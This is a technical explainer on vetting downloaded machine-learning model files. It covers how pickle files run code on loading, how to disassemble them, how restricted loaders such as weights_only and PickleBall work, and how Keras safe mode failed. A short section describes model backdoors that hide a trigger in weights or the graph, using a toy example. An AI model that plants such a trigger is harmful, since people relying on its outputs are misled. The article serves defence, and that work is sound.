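# Vetting a downloaded AI model: pickle files, ONNX graphs and the limits of malware scanners

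## What a model file contains and how it can do harm

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. Training one takes a lot of data and computing time, so many people download a model that somebody else has trained, usually from a hub, a website that hosts models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues surveyed the field in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

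A model file is the file, or set of files, that stores a trained model. In some formats, it can contain code that runs when the user opens it. Even a file that opens harmlessly may contain a model that someone has altered to give wrong answers.

### Weights and computational graph

A model has two parts. The weights are the numbers it learned in training. The computational graph is the set of connected operations that turn the input into the output. Each kind of operation, such as matrix multiplication or comparison, is called an operator.

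A very small model shows both. Suppose a cold store has two thermometers, and an alarm should sound when their readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 3 degrees. A network with two layers can do this:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_1 x + b_1), \qquad y = W_2 h + b_2$$

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b_2 = -3$$

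The alarm sounds when $y$ is positive. With readings of 20 and 26, the first multiplication gives −6 and 6. The maximum replaces the negative number with zero, the second layer adds 0 and 6, and subtracting 3 leaves $y = 3$, so the alarm sounds. With readings of 20 and 21, $y = −2$, so the alarm does not sound.

The weights here are nine numbers: four in $W_1$, two in $b_1$, two in $W_2$ and one in $b_2$. The graph has five steps: multiply, add, replace negatives with zero, multiply, add. A large language model has billions of weights and a far longer graph, but it has the same two parts.

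The model's behaviour depends on both the numbers and the graph. Removing the third step while keeping all nine numbers makes the two differences cancel, so $y$ is −3 for every pair of readings and the alarm never sounds. Somebody can therefore corrupt a model by changing the numbers or the graph.

### How a model becomes a file

A program that is using a model holds it in memory as objects. Serialisation turns those objects into bytes that a disk can store. Loading, or deserialisation, turns the bytes back into objects, and the loader is the program that does this.

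The obvious way to serialise the thermometer model is to write its nine numbers in an agreed order and note which belong to which matrix. The loader then only has to copy numbers. Pickle, the serialisation module that comes with the programming language Python, works differently because it has to handle almost any Python object, and copying cannot restore some of them. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an object whose weights sit in a separate file, so restoring it means calling a function that reads that file. A pickle file is therefore a sequence of instructions, which a small virtual machine inside Python carries out. Some instructions import a callable, meaning a Python function or class, and others call it.

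The pickle file does not contain the function's own code. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module, pickle stores functions and classes by name, and Python looks the name up on the computer that loads the file. An ordinary Python installation already contains functions that delete files or start other programs, so an attacker doesn't need to include harmful code. The file can name a harmless-looking function on the victim's computer and have the loader call it with harmful arguments. The loader is working as designed when it does this. The developers therefore advise, "Only unpickle data you trust."

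Digregorio and colleagues classify the common formats by how they represent the model and how much of it they store. A code-based format, such as pickle, contains instructions that the loader carries out, while a data-based format contains only values and descriptions in a fixed layout. Some files contain everything a loader needs to restore the model. Others contain only the weights, so the user must get the graph from somewhere else.

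| Format | Code-based or data-based | Whole model or weights only | Where the graph comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle (often .pkl, .pt or .pth) | Code-based | Either, depending on what the publisher saved | Python classes on the user's computer, which a whole-model file refers to by name |
| Safetensors | Data-based | Weights only | Separate code |
| GGUF | Data-based | Weights with settings and vocabulary, but no graph | The runtime |
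| ONNX | Data-based | Whole model | The file |
| Keras (.keras) | Data-based, though a file can embed Python code | Whole model | A description in the file, which the Keras library turns into layers |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data-based | Whole model | The file |

The two distinctions are easiest to confuse in PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks. Its developers recommend saving only the weights, and many publishers do, but PyTorch's ordinary save function writes pickle either way. A PyTorch file meant to hold only weights is therefore still a code-based file, and a stranger can put other instructions in it.

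GGUF, a format for running language models on ordinary computers, doesn't fit the second distinction well. According to the specification from ggml, the software project behind it, a GGUF file contains all the information needed to load the model, including the vocabulary and often a template for laying out a conversation. But it gives only the name of the architecture, such as "llama". The runtime, the program that runs a loaded model on inputs, supplies the matching graph. The developers list a stored graph as a possible future extension.

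Weights-only files remove one risk, but the user must still get the architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares the inputs from somebody. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) calls this shifting trust. If those parts come as Python files from the same stranger who published the weights, the user is still running a stranger's code.

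### A data-based file is not always safe to load

Safetensors is the clearest example of a safe format. A file consists of a short header and raw numbers, and according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading one cannot run arbitrary code. Kellas and colleagues also consider it secure, citing independent audits. The other data-based formats need more care because they describe a whole model, which the loader has to build from the description.

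Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a .keras file, a ZIP archive with the weights in one part and the architecture in another, as JSON text. Kovelamudi and Chollet, in *Save, serialize, and export models*, note that the archive leaves out the Python code for custom layers. JSON is plain data, but to rebuild a layer, the loader reads a name from the text and imports whatever that name refers to. Digregorio and colleagues found in 2025 that Keras checked these names far too loosely. A file with no code in it could make the loader call functions unrelated to neural networks, even with the library's "safe mode" on.

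This was one of six previously unknown flaws they found in Keras and in Skops, a data-based format for the scikit-learn library. Each let a model file run arbitrary code when loaded. Keras's maintainers responded with an allowlist of modules a file may name, which the researchers then bypassed by using functions inside Keras itself. The maintainers fixed that too, but Google's security team told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

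A SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow library, contains a graph, and some of TensorFlow's operators can do much more than arithmetic. TensorFlow's developers write in their security policy that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". They recommend running such models only in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) disagrees with this emphasis and describes SavedModel as inherently more secure than pickle because it does not support the direct execution of arbitrary Python code. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* guide confirms that saving a model's functions stores no Python. For somebody deciding whether to load a stranger's file, the developers' view is still the one to act on, because the absence of Python makes little difference if the file's operators can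 reach the disk or the network.

ONNX, an open format for moving models between libraries, also stores a graph, but it is safer. Its specification requires the graph to describe a computation without side effects, built from a defined set of operators. A model may depend on additional operator sets, but it must declare them, and a runtime that lacks any of them must reject the model. Digregorio and colleagues judge arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely. Kellas and colleagues are a little more cautious, saying that some ONNX operations could be abused in specific settings, though they know of no real attack.

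So the format narrows down what can happen on loading, and the loader decides the rest.

### Two kinds of harm

Malicious code that runs when a model file is loaded attacks the computer before the model has produced any output. It has all the rights of the user who loaded the file, and it harms whoever owns the machine or has data on it. Researchers have found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face that collected system details, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's computer.

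A backdoor is hidden behaviour that changes a model's answers only when the input contains a particular trigger. A saboteur could silence the alarm for any realistic readings by setting the last weight of the thermometer model to −300, but the first test with one warm thermometer would expose the change. A backdoored version would respond correctly to nearly every pair of readings but stay silent when, say, the first thermometer showed exactly 17.31 degrees. Loading the file doesn't activate the backdoor, and it may have no effect for months afterwards. It harms the people who rely on the model's output, who may never have handled the file.

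An attacker can build a backdoor into either part of the model. A weight backdoor alters the learned numbers but not the graph. A graph backdoor, which researchers also call an architectural backdoor, adds operations to the graph.

The two harms are easier to tell apart by their targets than by when they occur. Digregorio and colleagues divide a model's life into loading, inference (running it on inputs) and further training. They point to recent attacks on the computer that begin only at inference, by misusing the library's legitimate functions. A file can therefore load without incident and still harm the computer later.

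One file can carry both malicious code and a backdoor in the model's weights, and the defences against them barely overlap. A sandbox can contain malicious code, but it does nothing about a backdoor, because the user still takes the model's answers out of the sandbox. Kellas and colleagues, whose system restricts what a pickle file may call, explicitly treat tampered weights as a separate problem, outside the scope of their work. A pickle file may also contain code that steals passwords alongside a model that has not been tampered with. The model's good answers then help the attacker, because they give the user no reason to look further.

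### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the defender can rely on. Here, the attacker is a stranger who publishes a model on a hub, and the victim downloads it. The attacker can put anything in the model file and can make it look legitimate, for instance by giving it a name one letter away from a popular model's. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's computer and, in the threat model that Digregorio and colleagues set out in 2025, cannot change the victim's settings either. The victim's operating system and machine-learning library are genuine, though they may have bugs.

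Confirmed attacks of this kind exist but seem to be rare. Digregorio and colleagues cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. They also cite the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That category is far broader, so the figure is not a count of attacks.

Almost all known malicious models use pickle, which remains hard to avoid. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21%, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, offered the model in no other format.

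Model hubs do only part of the vetting and largely leave the person downloading a model to decide whether to trust it. Digregorio and colleagues compared five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented active scanning of uploaded files. PyTorch Hub's loading command fetches a repository and runs its Python code with no automated check.

### The order of checks

The checks range from those that execute nothing in the file to those that need a working model. Not every file needs all of them. For example, a safetensors file has no callables to restrict, but its model still needs testing.

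1. Identify the format. The file extension is only a hint: .pt and .pth are conventions, and PyTorch has saved its files as ZIP archives since version 1.6, just as Keras does. It also pays to look at the whole repository, since publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it.
2. Read the file without loading it. A suitable tool can list the callables that a pickle file names without calling any of them.
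3. Restrict the loader. A restricted loader refuses any callable outside its allowlist, and a sandbox limits the damage if something gets through.
4. Scan. A scanner examines the file and reports whether it looks malicious. The restrictions should already be in place by then, because a clean report is a poor reason to lift them.
5. Convert the model to a data-based format. Somebody has to load a pickle file once in order to convert it, so this step depends on the third. Conversion leaves pickle's instructions behind but carries any backdoor along.
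6. Inspect the graph, which an ONNX file sets out operator by operator, for operations that the model has no need of.
7. Test the model on inputs whose correct answers are already known. This can reveal a model that is broken or crudely sabotaged, but a backdoor will pass unless one of the test inputs happens to contain its trigger.

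## Reading a pickle file without running it

A user can read the instructions in a pickle file before letting Python run them. This is relatively easy because the virtual machine that runs them is very simple.

### The pickle machine

Python processes a pickle file with a virtual machine called the pickle machine, which works through the file's instructions, or opcodes, one at a time from beginning to end. Its main working area is a stack, a pile of objects that grows and shrinks at the top. Applegate and Kellas (2026) estimate in *PICKLEFUZZER* that about half of the opcodes push new data, such as a number or a string, onto the stack. Others take several objects off and put one back, such as a list containing them all.

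The machine also has a memo, a numbered store for objects that will be used again. If two layers of a model share a matrix, the file can describe the matrix once and have the machine fetch it from the memo the second time. The last opcode, STOP, returns the object on top of the stack, which for a model file is the model or a dictionary of its weights.

According to the comments in Python's source code, the machine has no loops, conditional instructions or arithmetic, and it executes each opcode once, in order. *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that the machine also keeps its instructions separate from its data, so a file cannot rewrite its own instructions partway through. These limits make a pickle file much easier to read than an ordinary program, since there are no branches to follow.

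In the same comments, the developers also say there are no function calls, but further down they describe the opcode REDUCE as applying a callable to its arguments. Once the machine calls a Python function, that function can loop, branch and calculate without limit, and none of this appears in the pickle file.

### A harmless example

The 37-byte pickle file below makes the loader call `len`, Python's built-in function for finding length, on the word "alarm". Python's pickletools module includes a disassembler, which translates the bytes into readable opcodes without running them. It prints each opcode's position in the file, its name and any argument. The last column is an addition to this output and shows the stack as it would be after each opcode ran, with the top on the right.

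| Byte | Opcode and argument | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 5 | (empty) |
| 2 | FRAME 26 | (empty) |
| 11 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins' | 'builtins' |
| 21 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'len' | 'builtins', 'len' |
| 26 | STACK_GLOBAL | the function `len` |
| 27 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'alarm' | the function `len`, 'alarm' |
| 34 | TUPLE1 | the function `len`, ('alarm',) |
| 35 | REDUCE | 5 |
| 36 | STOP | (empty; the result is 5) |

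The first two opcodes are PROTO, which gives the version of the pickle format, and FRAME, which groups the next 26 bytes so that the loader can fetch them together. The machine then pushes two strings, the name of a module and the name of something inside it, which are still only text. STACK_GLOBAL takes both strings off the stack, imports the module and pushes the function itself. The machine then pushes the string "alarm", and TUPLE1 wraps it in a tuple, the kind of fixed list in which Python passes arguments. REDUCE takes the function and the tuple off the stack, calls the function with those arguments and pushes the result.

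Python's pickle module would produce a file six bytes longer, because it saves nearly every object in the memo in case the object is needed again. A function in pickletools removes the unused entries, which keeps the table short.

The disassembler never computes the 5. It keeps only a crude stack of its own, mainly to check that no opcode removes more objects than the stack holds. The real machine does call the function, and it would call one that deletes files in the same way. The listing would show that function's name in the same place.

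### Importing, invoking and altering

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a scanner of the same name, sorts the opcodes that matter for security into three groups.

| Group | Opcodes | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL | Reads the names of a module and a callable directly from the file, then imports and pushes the callable |
| Import | STACK_GLOBAL | Does the same with two names from the stack |
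| Import | EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Reads a number and looks up the matching callable in a registry on the loading computer |
| Invoke | REDUCE | Takes a callable and its arguments off the stack, makes the call and pushes the result |
| Invoke | NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX | Takes a class and arguments off the stack and creates an object of that class |
| Invoke | BUILD | Takes saved values off the stack and restores them in the object underneath |
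| Alter | APPEND, APPENDS, ADDITEMS | Adds items to an existing list or set |
| Alter | SETITEM, SETITEMS | Adds or replaces entries in an existing dictionary |

Two older opcodes, INST and OBJ, also create objects, and modern versions of Python still execute them. The version number at the start of a file does not reliably indicate which opcodes follow, because the loader accepts opcodes from every version.

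Python runs a module's code the first time a program imports it, so importing a callable can be harmful even if the program never calls it. Trail of Bits therefore considers GLOBAL dangerous by itself. The module must already be on the computer, so on a clean installation the risk is smaller than with REDUCE. The risk grows if the user has also downloaded Python files from the model's repository.

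BUILD is also easy to underestimate, because it can run code. If an object's class has a `__setstate__` method, BUILD calls it with the saved values, and that method can do anything Python can. The documentation for Python's pickle module gives a harmless example, an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle cannot save an open file, so when the object is loaded, `__setstate__` reopens the file and reads forward to the line where the object had stopped.

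The opcodes that alter objects mostly do routine work, such as filling a dictionary with weights. Qin and colleagues include them because the object on the stack may be one that the file has imported from the running Python program. Changing that object can affect what the program does afterwards.

### Why pickle calls functions at all

Pickle has opcodes for Python's basic types, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, but not for classes that libraries define, such as the tensor, the array of numbers in which PyTorch stores weights. A library's programmers can specify how to rebuild an object by giving its class a `__reduce__` method.

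When somebody saves such an object, pickle calls `__reduce__`, which normally returns a callable and its arguments. It can also return the object's saved values, items to add to a list, and entries to add to a dictionary. Pickle translates these into opcodes: an import for the callable, REDUCE for the call, BUILD for the saved values, APPENDS for the list items, and SETITEMS for the dictionary entries.

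The method runs on the publisher's computer, and only its result goes into the file. The call described by that result runs on the computer of whoever loads the file. The loader reads a name and some arguments, but cannot determine whether they came from a legitimate class or from somebody who wrote the opcodes by hand.

Removing the calls would break legitimate models, such as the one from Kellas and colleagues that keeps its weights in a separate file. In that model, `__reduce__` returns the function that reads the file and the filename to pass to it.

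A REDUCE opcode, which calls a function, is not a sign of an attack, because even trivial data can produce one. For example, a sample listing in Python's source code shows the pickle of a short list that includes three raw bytes, `b'abc'`. The two oldest versions of the pickle format have no opcode for raw bytes, so pickle writes a text string and a call to a function that encodes it.

Python's developers once tried to limit which functions a pickle file could call. Up to version 2.2, the loader checked whether somebody had registered or marked a function as safe. The developers removed these checks in version 2.3, released in 2003, and their comments describe the change as abandoning "any pretense that it might be safe" to load a stranger's file. They explain that nobody had done the analysis needed to guarantee safety and that no use of pickle justified the work, though this was before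 people downloaded trained models from strangers by the million.

### Finding the pickle in a PyTorch file

A PyTorch file is usually a ZIP archive with the pickle inside it. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives the layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
│   ├── 1
│   └── …
└── version
```

The numbers are in the data folder, with a separate file for each block of memory. The pickle, data.pkl, contains the names and shapes of the tensors and the instructions for rebuilding them, with references to the blocks in the data folder. If the thermometer model's weights were saved this way, the data folder would hold four files, one for each matrix or vector. At four bytes per number, the nine weights would take 36 bytes. In a large language model, the data folder can be many gigabytes while data.pkl stays small, so the part that needs reading is a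 tiny share of the download.

Opening the archive with an ordinary ZIP program executes nothing in it. After extracting data.pkl, the user can disassemble it with this command:

```
python -m pickletools data.pkl
```

The similar command `python -m pickle` also displays a pickle file's contents, but it loads the file to do so, which runs any malicious code inside. For files from untrusted sources, Python's *pickletools* documentation recommends `python -m pickletools` because it does not execute the opcodes.

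The next step is to collect the names from the import opcodes. PyTorch saves in version 2 of the pickle format by default, and in that version each name is easy to spot because it follows a GLOBAL opcode. For STACK_GLOBAL, the reader has to look back for the two strings, as in the `len` example, and one of them may come from the memo. Version 2 also uses some module names from Python 2, so `builtins` appears as `__builtin__`.

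For the thermometer weights, the list would have three entries: a dictionary class, a class for blocks of 32-bit numbers and a PyTorch function that rebuilds a tensor. The list for a whole saved model will be longer, because each kind of layer has its own class.

Several tools make the list automatically. PyTorch's function `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` disassembles the pickle in an archive and returns every callable outside PyTorch's allowlist. Hugging Face shows the imports beside each pickle file on its website and highlights suspicious ones, so a user can check them before downloading the file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site also reads the opcodes with pickletools, but the result is not foolproof. Trail of Bits' tool Fickling goes further and reconstructs an equivalent Python program from the opcodes. For the example above, that program is essentially the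 single call `len('alarm')`.

Anyone doing this by hand should look for every pickle in the file. A model in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format that stores code along with the weights, has a second one, constants.pkl, according to PyTorch's description of the format. Files from before PyTorch 1.6 contain several pickles in a row and are not ZIP archives. The disassembler stops at the first STOP instruction, so in those files it shows only the first pickle, which contains just an identifying number.

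### What the list of callables cannot settle

Some names are reason enough to reject a file. For example, a model file should not call a function that starts other programs. Many names are harder to judge, because the same callable can be harmless or harmful depending on its arguments.

Both legitimate models and attackers use `getattr`, a built-in Python function that takes an object and the name of one of its attributes and returns that attribute. Given a layer and the word "weight", it returns the layer's weights. Many models in the YOLO family, which detect objects in images, use `getattr` when Python rebuilds them. Attackers use it because it can fetch a callable that no import opcode in the file names. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that somebody had trained further, and they used `getattr`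 legitimately.

To tell the two uses apart, the reader has to follow the stack to see which object and attribute name were passed to `getattr` and what the file did with the result. With nine opcodes this takes a minute, but Qin and colleagues traced one malicious model through 258 steps, only two of which concerned the attack.

Following the stack also has limits, because an argument may be the result of an earlier call, and a disassembler doesn't make calls. PyTorch's developers warn of a harmless case involving NumPy, a library for numerical arrays. Some NumPy classes are created only while the file is loading, so they are missing from the list that `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` returns. The restricted loader can therefore refuse a file even after the user has approved every callable on the list.

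The EXT opcodes cause a similar problem, since the file contains only a number and the name it stands for is in a registry on the loading computer. Qin and colleagues found that a pickle file can alter this registry before using it, so even a reader who looks the number up may get the wrong name. The alteration does appear in the listing. A model file has no obvious reason to touch the registry, so any sign that it does is a good reason to reject the file.

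Finally, the disassembler may read a file differently from the loader. Pickle has no official specification, and pickletools is implemented separately from Python's two loaders, one written in Python and a faster one in C. Applegate and Kellas ran all three implementations on randomly generated pickle files and found 14 discrepancies. They judged that four of these could let a malicious file past a security scanner. Python's maintainers have released six fixes so far, but the experiment could not rule out other discrepancies.

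### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% seems to conflict with a newer count by Qin and colleagues, who found pickle files in only 9.3% of popular Hugging Face repositories. Both teams defined popular as having at least about 1,000 downloads a month.

The counts differ mainly because the repositories differ in age. Kellas and colleagues counted every popular repository that existed in March 2025, however old. Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 out of 10,023. Older repositories are more likely to hold a leftover pickle file beside a safetensors version.

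The methods also differ, though this probably matters much less. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. Qin and colleagues first collected 10,125 files with any of 13 extensions that often indicate pickle. Hugging Face had already scanned 8,859 of these as pickle. Qin's team checked the rest, for instance by loading PyTorch files in an isolated container, and ruled out 580. Relying on extensions alone would have inflated their count by about 6%, far too little to explain the gap.

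Neither percentage describes all the popular models on the site today. If all 16,661 repositories in the older count had stayed popular and kept their files, adding the 10,023 newer ones would give a rough estimate of about 32% overall.

In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files accounted for about 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. Of those downloads, 1.7 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so the total overstates how often people load pickle. Repositories with only pickle had more than 400 million.

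Even well-known publishers release new pickle files. Qin and colleagues found them in recent repositories from NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI. The most popular of these repositories, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

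## Loading a pickle file with restricted rights

Checking a pickle file's list of callables by hand protects the user only if somebody does it before every load. A restricted loader checks the names automatically and stops at the first one that isn't on its allowlist.

### How the loader enforces an allowlist

A restricted loader differs from the ordinary one in how it handles import opcodes. It looks up the full name in a table of permitted callables and pushes the matching callable onto the stack. If the name is not in the table, it raises an error. If the table lacked `len`, the 37-byte example file would fail at byte 26, where the ordinary loader imports the function, and loading would stop before the call at byte 35.

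Since late 2022, PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has had a restricted loader, which the `weights_only` option turns on. The first version, described in PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, permitted Python's basic types, such as numbers, strings, lists and dictionaries, and a few of PyTorch's own, such as tensors and the blocks of memory behind them. Users originally had to turn the option on, but since version 2.6 it has been on by default unless the program supplies its own pickle module.

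According to PyTorch's documentation, the restricted loader cannot import anything new while it reads a file, which prevents the file from running a module's code by importing it. The loader also restricts the BUILD opcode, which can run a method of an object's class, to restoring only tensors, parameters and ordered dictionaries by default.

The thermometer model's weights would load normally, since PyTorch permits all three callables in that file. If a file contains a callable that PyTorch doesn't permit, loading stops with an error message that names the callable and offers two ways to continue. The user can add the callable to the allowlist or load the file again with `weights_only` off. The second option is quicker and, according to the message, "will likely succeed", but it removes the protection, so the file can run arbitrary code. Both options come with a warning to use them only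 if the source is trusted.

PyTorch's documentation recommends switching the option off (`weights_only=False`) for an old file that contains a whole model, but PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the version that came with release 2.6.0, forbids loading any untrusted file that way. The two are compatible only if the documentation means files whose source the user already trusts. The security policy applies to any file from a stranger.

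### What the restriction costs

An allowlist designed for weights also refuses legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of the 4,553 repositories that offered only pickle, and used Fickling to list the callables in their files. This worked for 1,426 repositories. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model referenced a callable that `weights_only` refuses by default. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 callables, many from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers, accounted for all the refusals.

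Some libraries deal with this by switching the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, turns `weights_only` off in its own loading function because its models need callables outside PyTorch's list. One of these models, which finds names in English text, has had more than a million downloads. Its documentation tells users to load it with Flair's function, so they may never learn that there was a restriction.

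A user can override the library by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. Every call to `torch.load` then uses the restricted loader, regardless of the library's own setting. The Flair model will no longer load, but the user gets an error and can decide what to do. The variable does not affect libraries that call Python's pickle module directly. Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the restriction off wherever a program has not specified it. On a shared machine, a user may want to check that nobody has set it.

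### A separate allowlist for each library

PyTorch has one default allowlist for all models, while PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, generates one for each library. In a legitimate file, every callable helps rebuild the model or one of its parts, and the library's source code shows what those parts are. PickleBall can therefore generate the allowlist before anyone opens a downloaded file.

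It starts with the class of the expected model and keeps a queue of classes to examine. What it does with each class depends on whether the class has a `__reduce__` method, which specifies how to rebuild an object:

- If there is no such method, PickleBall lets the file import the class. It then adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
- If there is one, PickleBall lets the file import and call whatever the method returns. It then adds the types of the arguments and saved values to the queue.

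The analysis ends when the queue is empty. For the model that keeps its weights in a separate file, the model class has no `__reduce__` method, so the analysis adds the class to the import list and the type of its one attribute, a tensor, to the queue. The tensor class has a `__reduce__` method that returns the function for reading the weights file, so the analysis adds that function to both the import list and the call list. The function's argument is a filename, which is plain text and needs no permission. The pickle file may then import the model class and the function, and call only the function.

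PickleBall keeps separate lists for imports and calls because its analysis often permits more than a model needs. The Flair models tested imported 34 different callables and called 6. PickleBall's lists for Flair allowed 1,186 callables to be imported but only 62 to be called.

The analysis can also permit too few callables, because Python lets a program add attributes to an object that the class's source code may not mention. When a file names an unlisted callable, PickleBall replaces it with a stub, an empty object that raises an error if anything uses it. Many files contain leftovers from training, such as the optimiser's settings, that the finished model never uses. Twelve Flair models loaded and worked even though the list lacked callables that their files named.

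Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Two scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to evade scanners. To pass the test, a harmless model had to load with PickleBall and give the same output as it did with the ordinary loader. The researchers also tested `weights_only` and two scanners on the same files.

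| Tool | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) | Malicious models passed (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (scanner) | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 0 (0%) | 40 (47.6%) |
| `weights_only` (restricted loader) | 95 (37.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| PickleBall (restricted loader) | 51 (20.2%) | 0 (0%) |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, and `weights_only` loaded 62.3%. Neither let a malicious payload run. The scanners, which rely on denylists, refused fewer harmless models but passed some malicious ones.

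PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |

For the other 12 libraries, PyTorch's default list was enough, and PickleBall did slightly worse. It failed on two speech models that load a second pickle file when they run, because the second file called something outside the allowlist. This comparison is a little unfair to PickleBall, since the researchers checked only that `weights_only` could load a model, not that the model then worked. The YOLO models account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Their files sometimes leave out the first part of a module's name, so a permitted class doesn't match its entry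 on the list.

The test also makes `weights_only` look more restrictive than it would be for most users, because a quarter of the harmless models were YOLO models and it refused all of them. The 15.4% from the survey of popular repositories is a better guide to how often it will refuse a downloaded pickle model.

The perfect score against malicious models does not show that an allowlist would stop an attacker who had studied it. Those files call functions that no model needs, so an allowlist blocks them. An informed attacker would instead try to do harm with the permitted callables, by combining them in unexpected ways or giving them unusual arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on either loader, but they say PickleBall does not rule one out.

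PickleBall is fast enough for everyday use, but it is still research software. Analysing a library took a median of 14 seconds and is necessary only when the library changes. Loading was 1.75% slower than with Python's slower loader, so the slowdown compared with the usual C version would be greater. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before analysing them, and the user has to know in advance which library and class a model belongs to.

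### Flaws in the loader itself

The program that enforces an allowlist can have bugs. In April 2025 an advisory disclosed that a malicious file could run code on the victim's computer even with `weights_only` on. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32434 in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and according to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), version 2.6.0 fixed it. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, notes in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), that PyTorch's documentation had described loading with `weights_only` as safe. People who had deliberately followed the security advice were therefore also at risk.

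Zhou is also credited with finding a later flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader did not check that an opcode for filling a dictionary was working on a dictionary, or that a block of numbers was as large as the file declared. A malicious file could therefore corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. Tightening the allowlist would not have fixed either mistake, because neither missing check involved the names of callables. Version 2.10.0 fixed both.

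Anyone relying on `weights_only` therefore needs PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, and an operating system's own package may be older. Debian's security tracker page *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases as vulnerable: bookworm, based on version 1.13.1, and trixie, based on 2.6.0.

PyTorch's documentation says that the developers try to prevent memory corruption when `weights_only` is used, but that it may still be possible. A file can also load correctly and cause damage later. For example, it may contain a tensor of indices that fall outside the array they refer to, and the user's program may then write to the wrong part of memory. The option also does not protect against denial of service, such as a file that uses up the computer's memory. PyTorch's security policy describes `weights_only` as secure to the developers' knowledge, but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors.

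An allowlist also checks only names, so relying on one means assuming that nobody has tampered with the installed Python packages those names refer to. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) shows that this assumption is a weakness.

### Keras and its safe mode

The restrictions on .keras files have failed more often than PyTorch's, even though the files describe their models in JSON. Keras introduced safe mode to deal with one feature, the Lambda layer, which lets a publisher put an arbitrary Python function into a model. The file stores that function as compiled Python code, and safe mode, which is on by default, refuses to load it. Digregorio and colleagues found that nobody had reported a vulnerability in safe mode before they began their work, but several were reported afterwards.

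| Vulnerability | What safe mode failed to stop | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | A file could name functions that had nothing to do with Keras | 3.9 |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A file could misuse functions inside Keras, even to turn safe mode off | 3.11.0 for CVE-2025-8747 |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored the setting for files in its older .h5 format | 3.11.3 |
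| CVE-2026-1462 | A file could make Keras load a separate TensorFlow model | Later than 3.13.0 |

The first fix failed because its allowlist was too coarse. PyTorch allows individual callables, but Keras allowed whole modules, so a malicious file could call any function in them, including ones written without security in mind. The resulting flaw, CVE-2025-8747, has a severity score of 8.6 (CVE, 2025). The developers then restricted a file's imports to the kinds of objects that Keras can save and added a denylist of risky internal functions.

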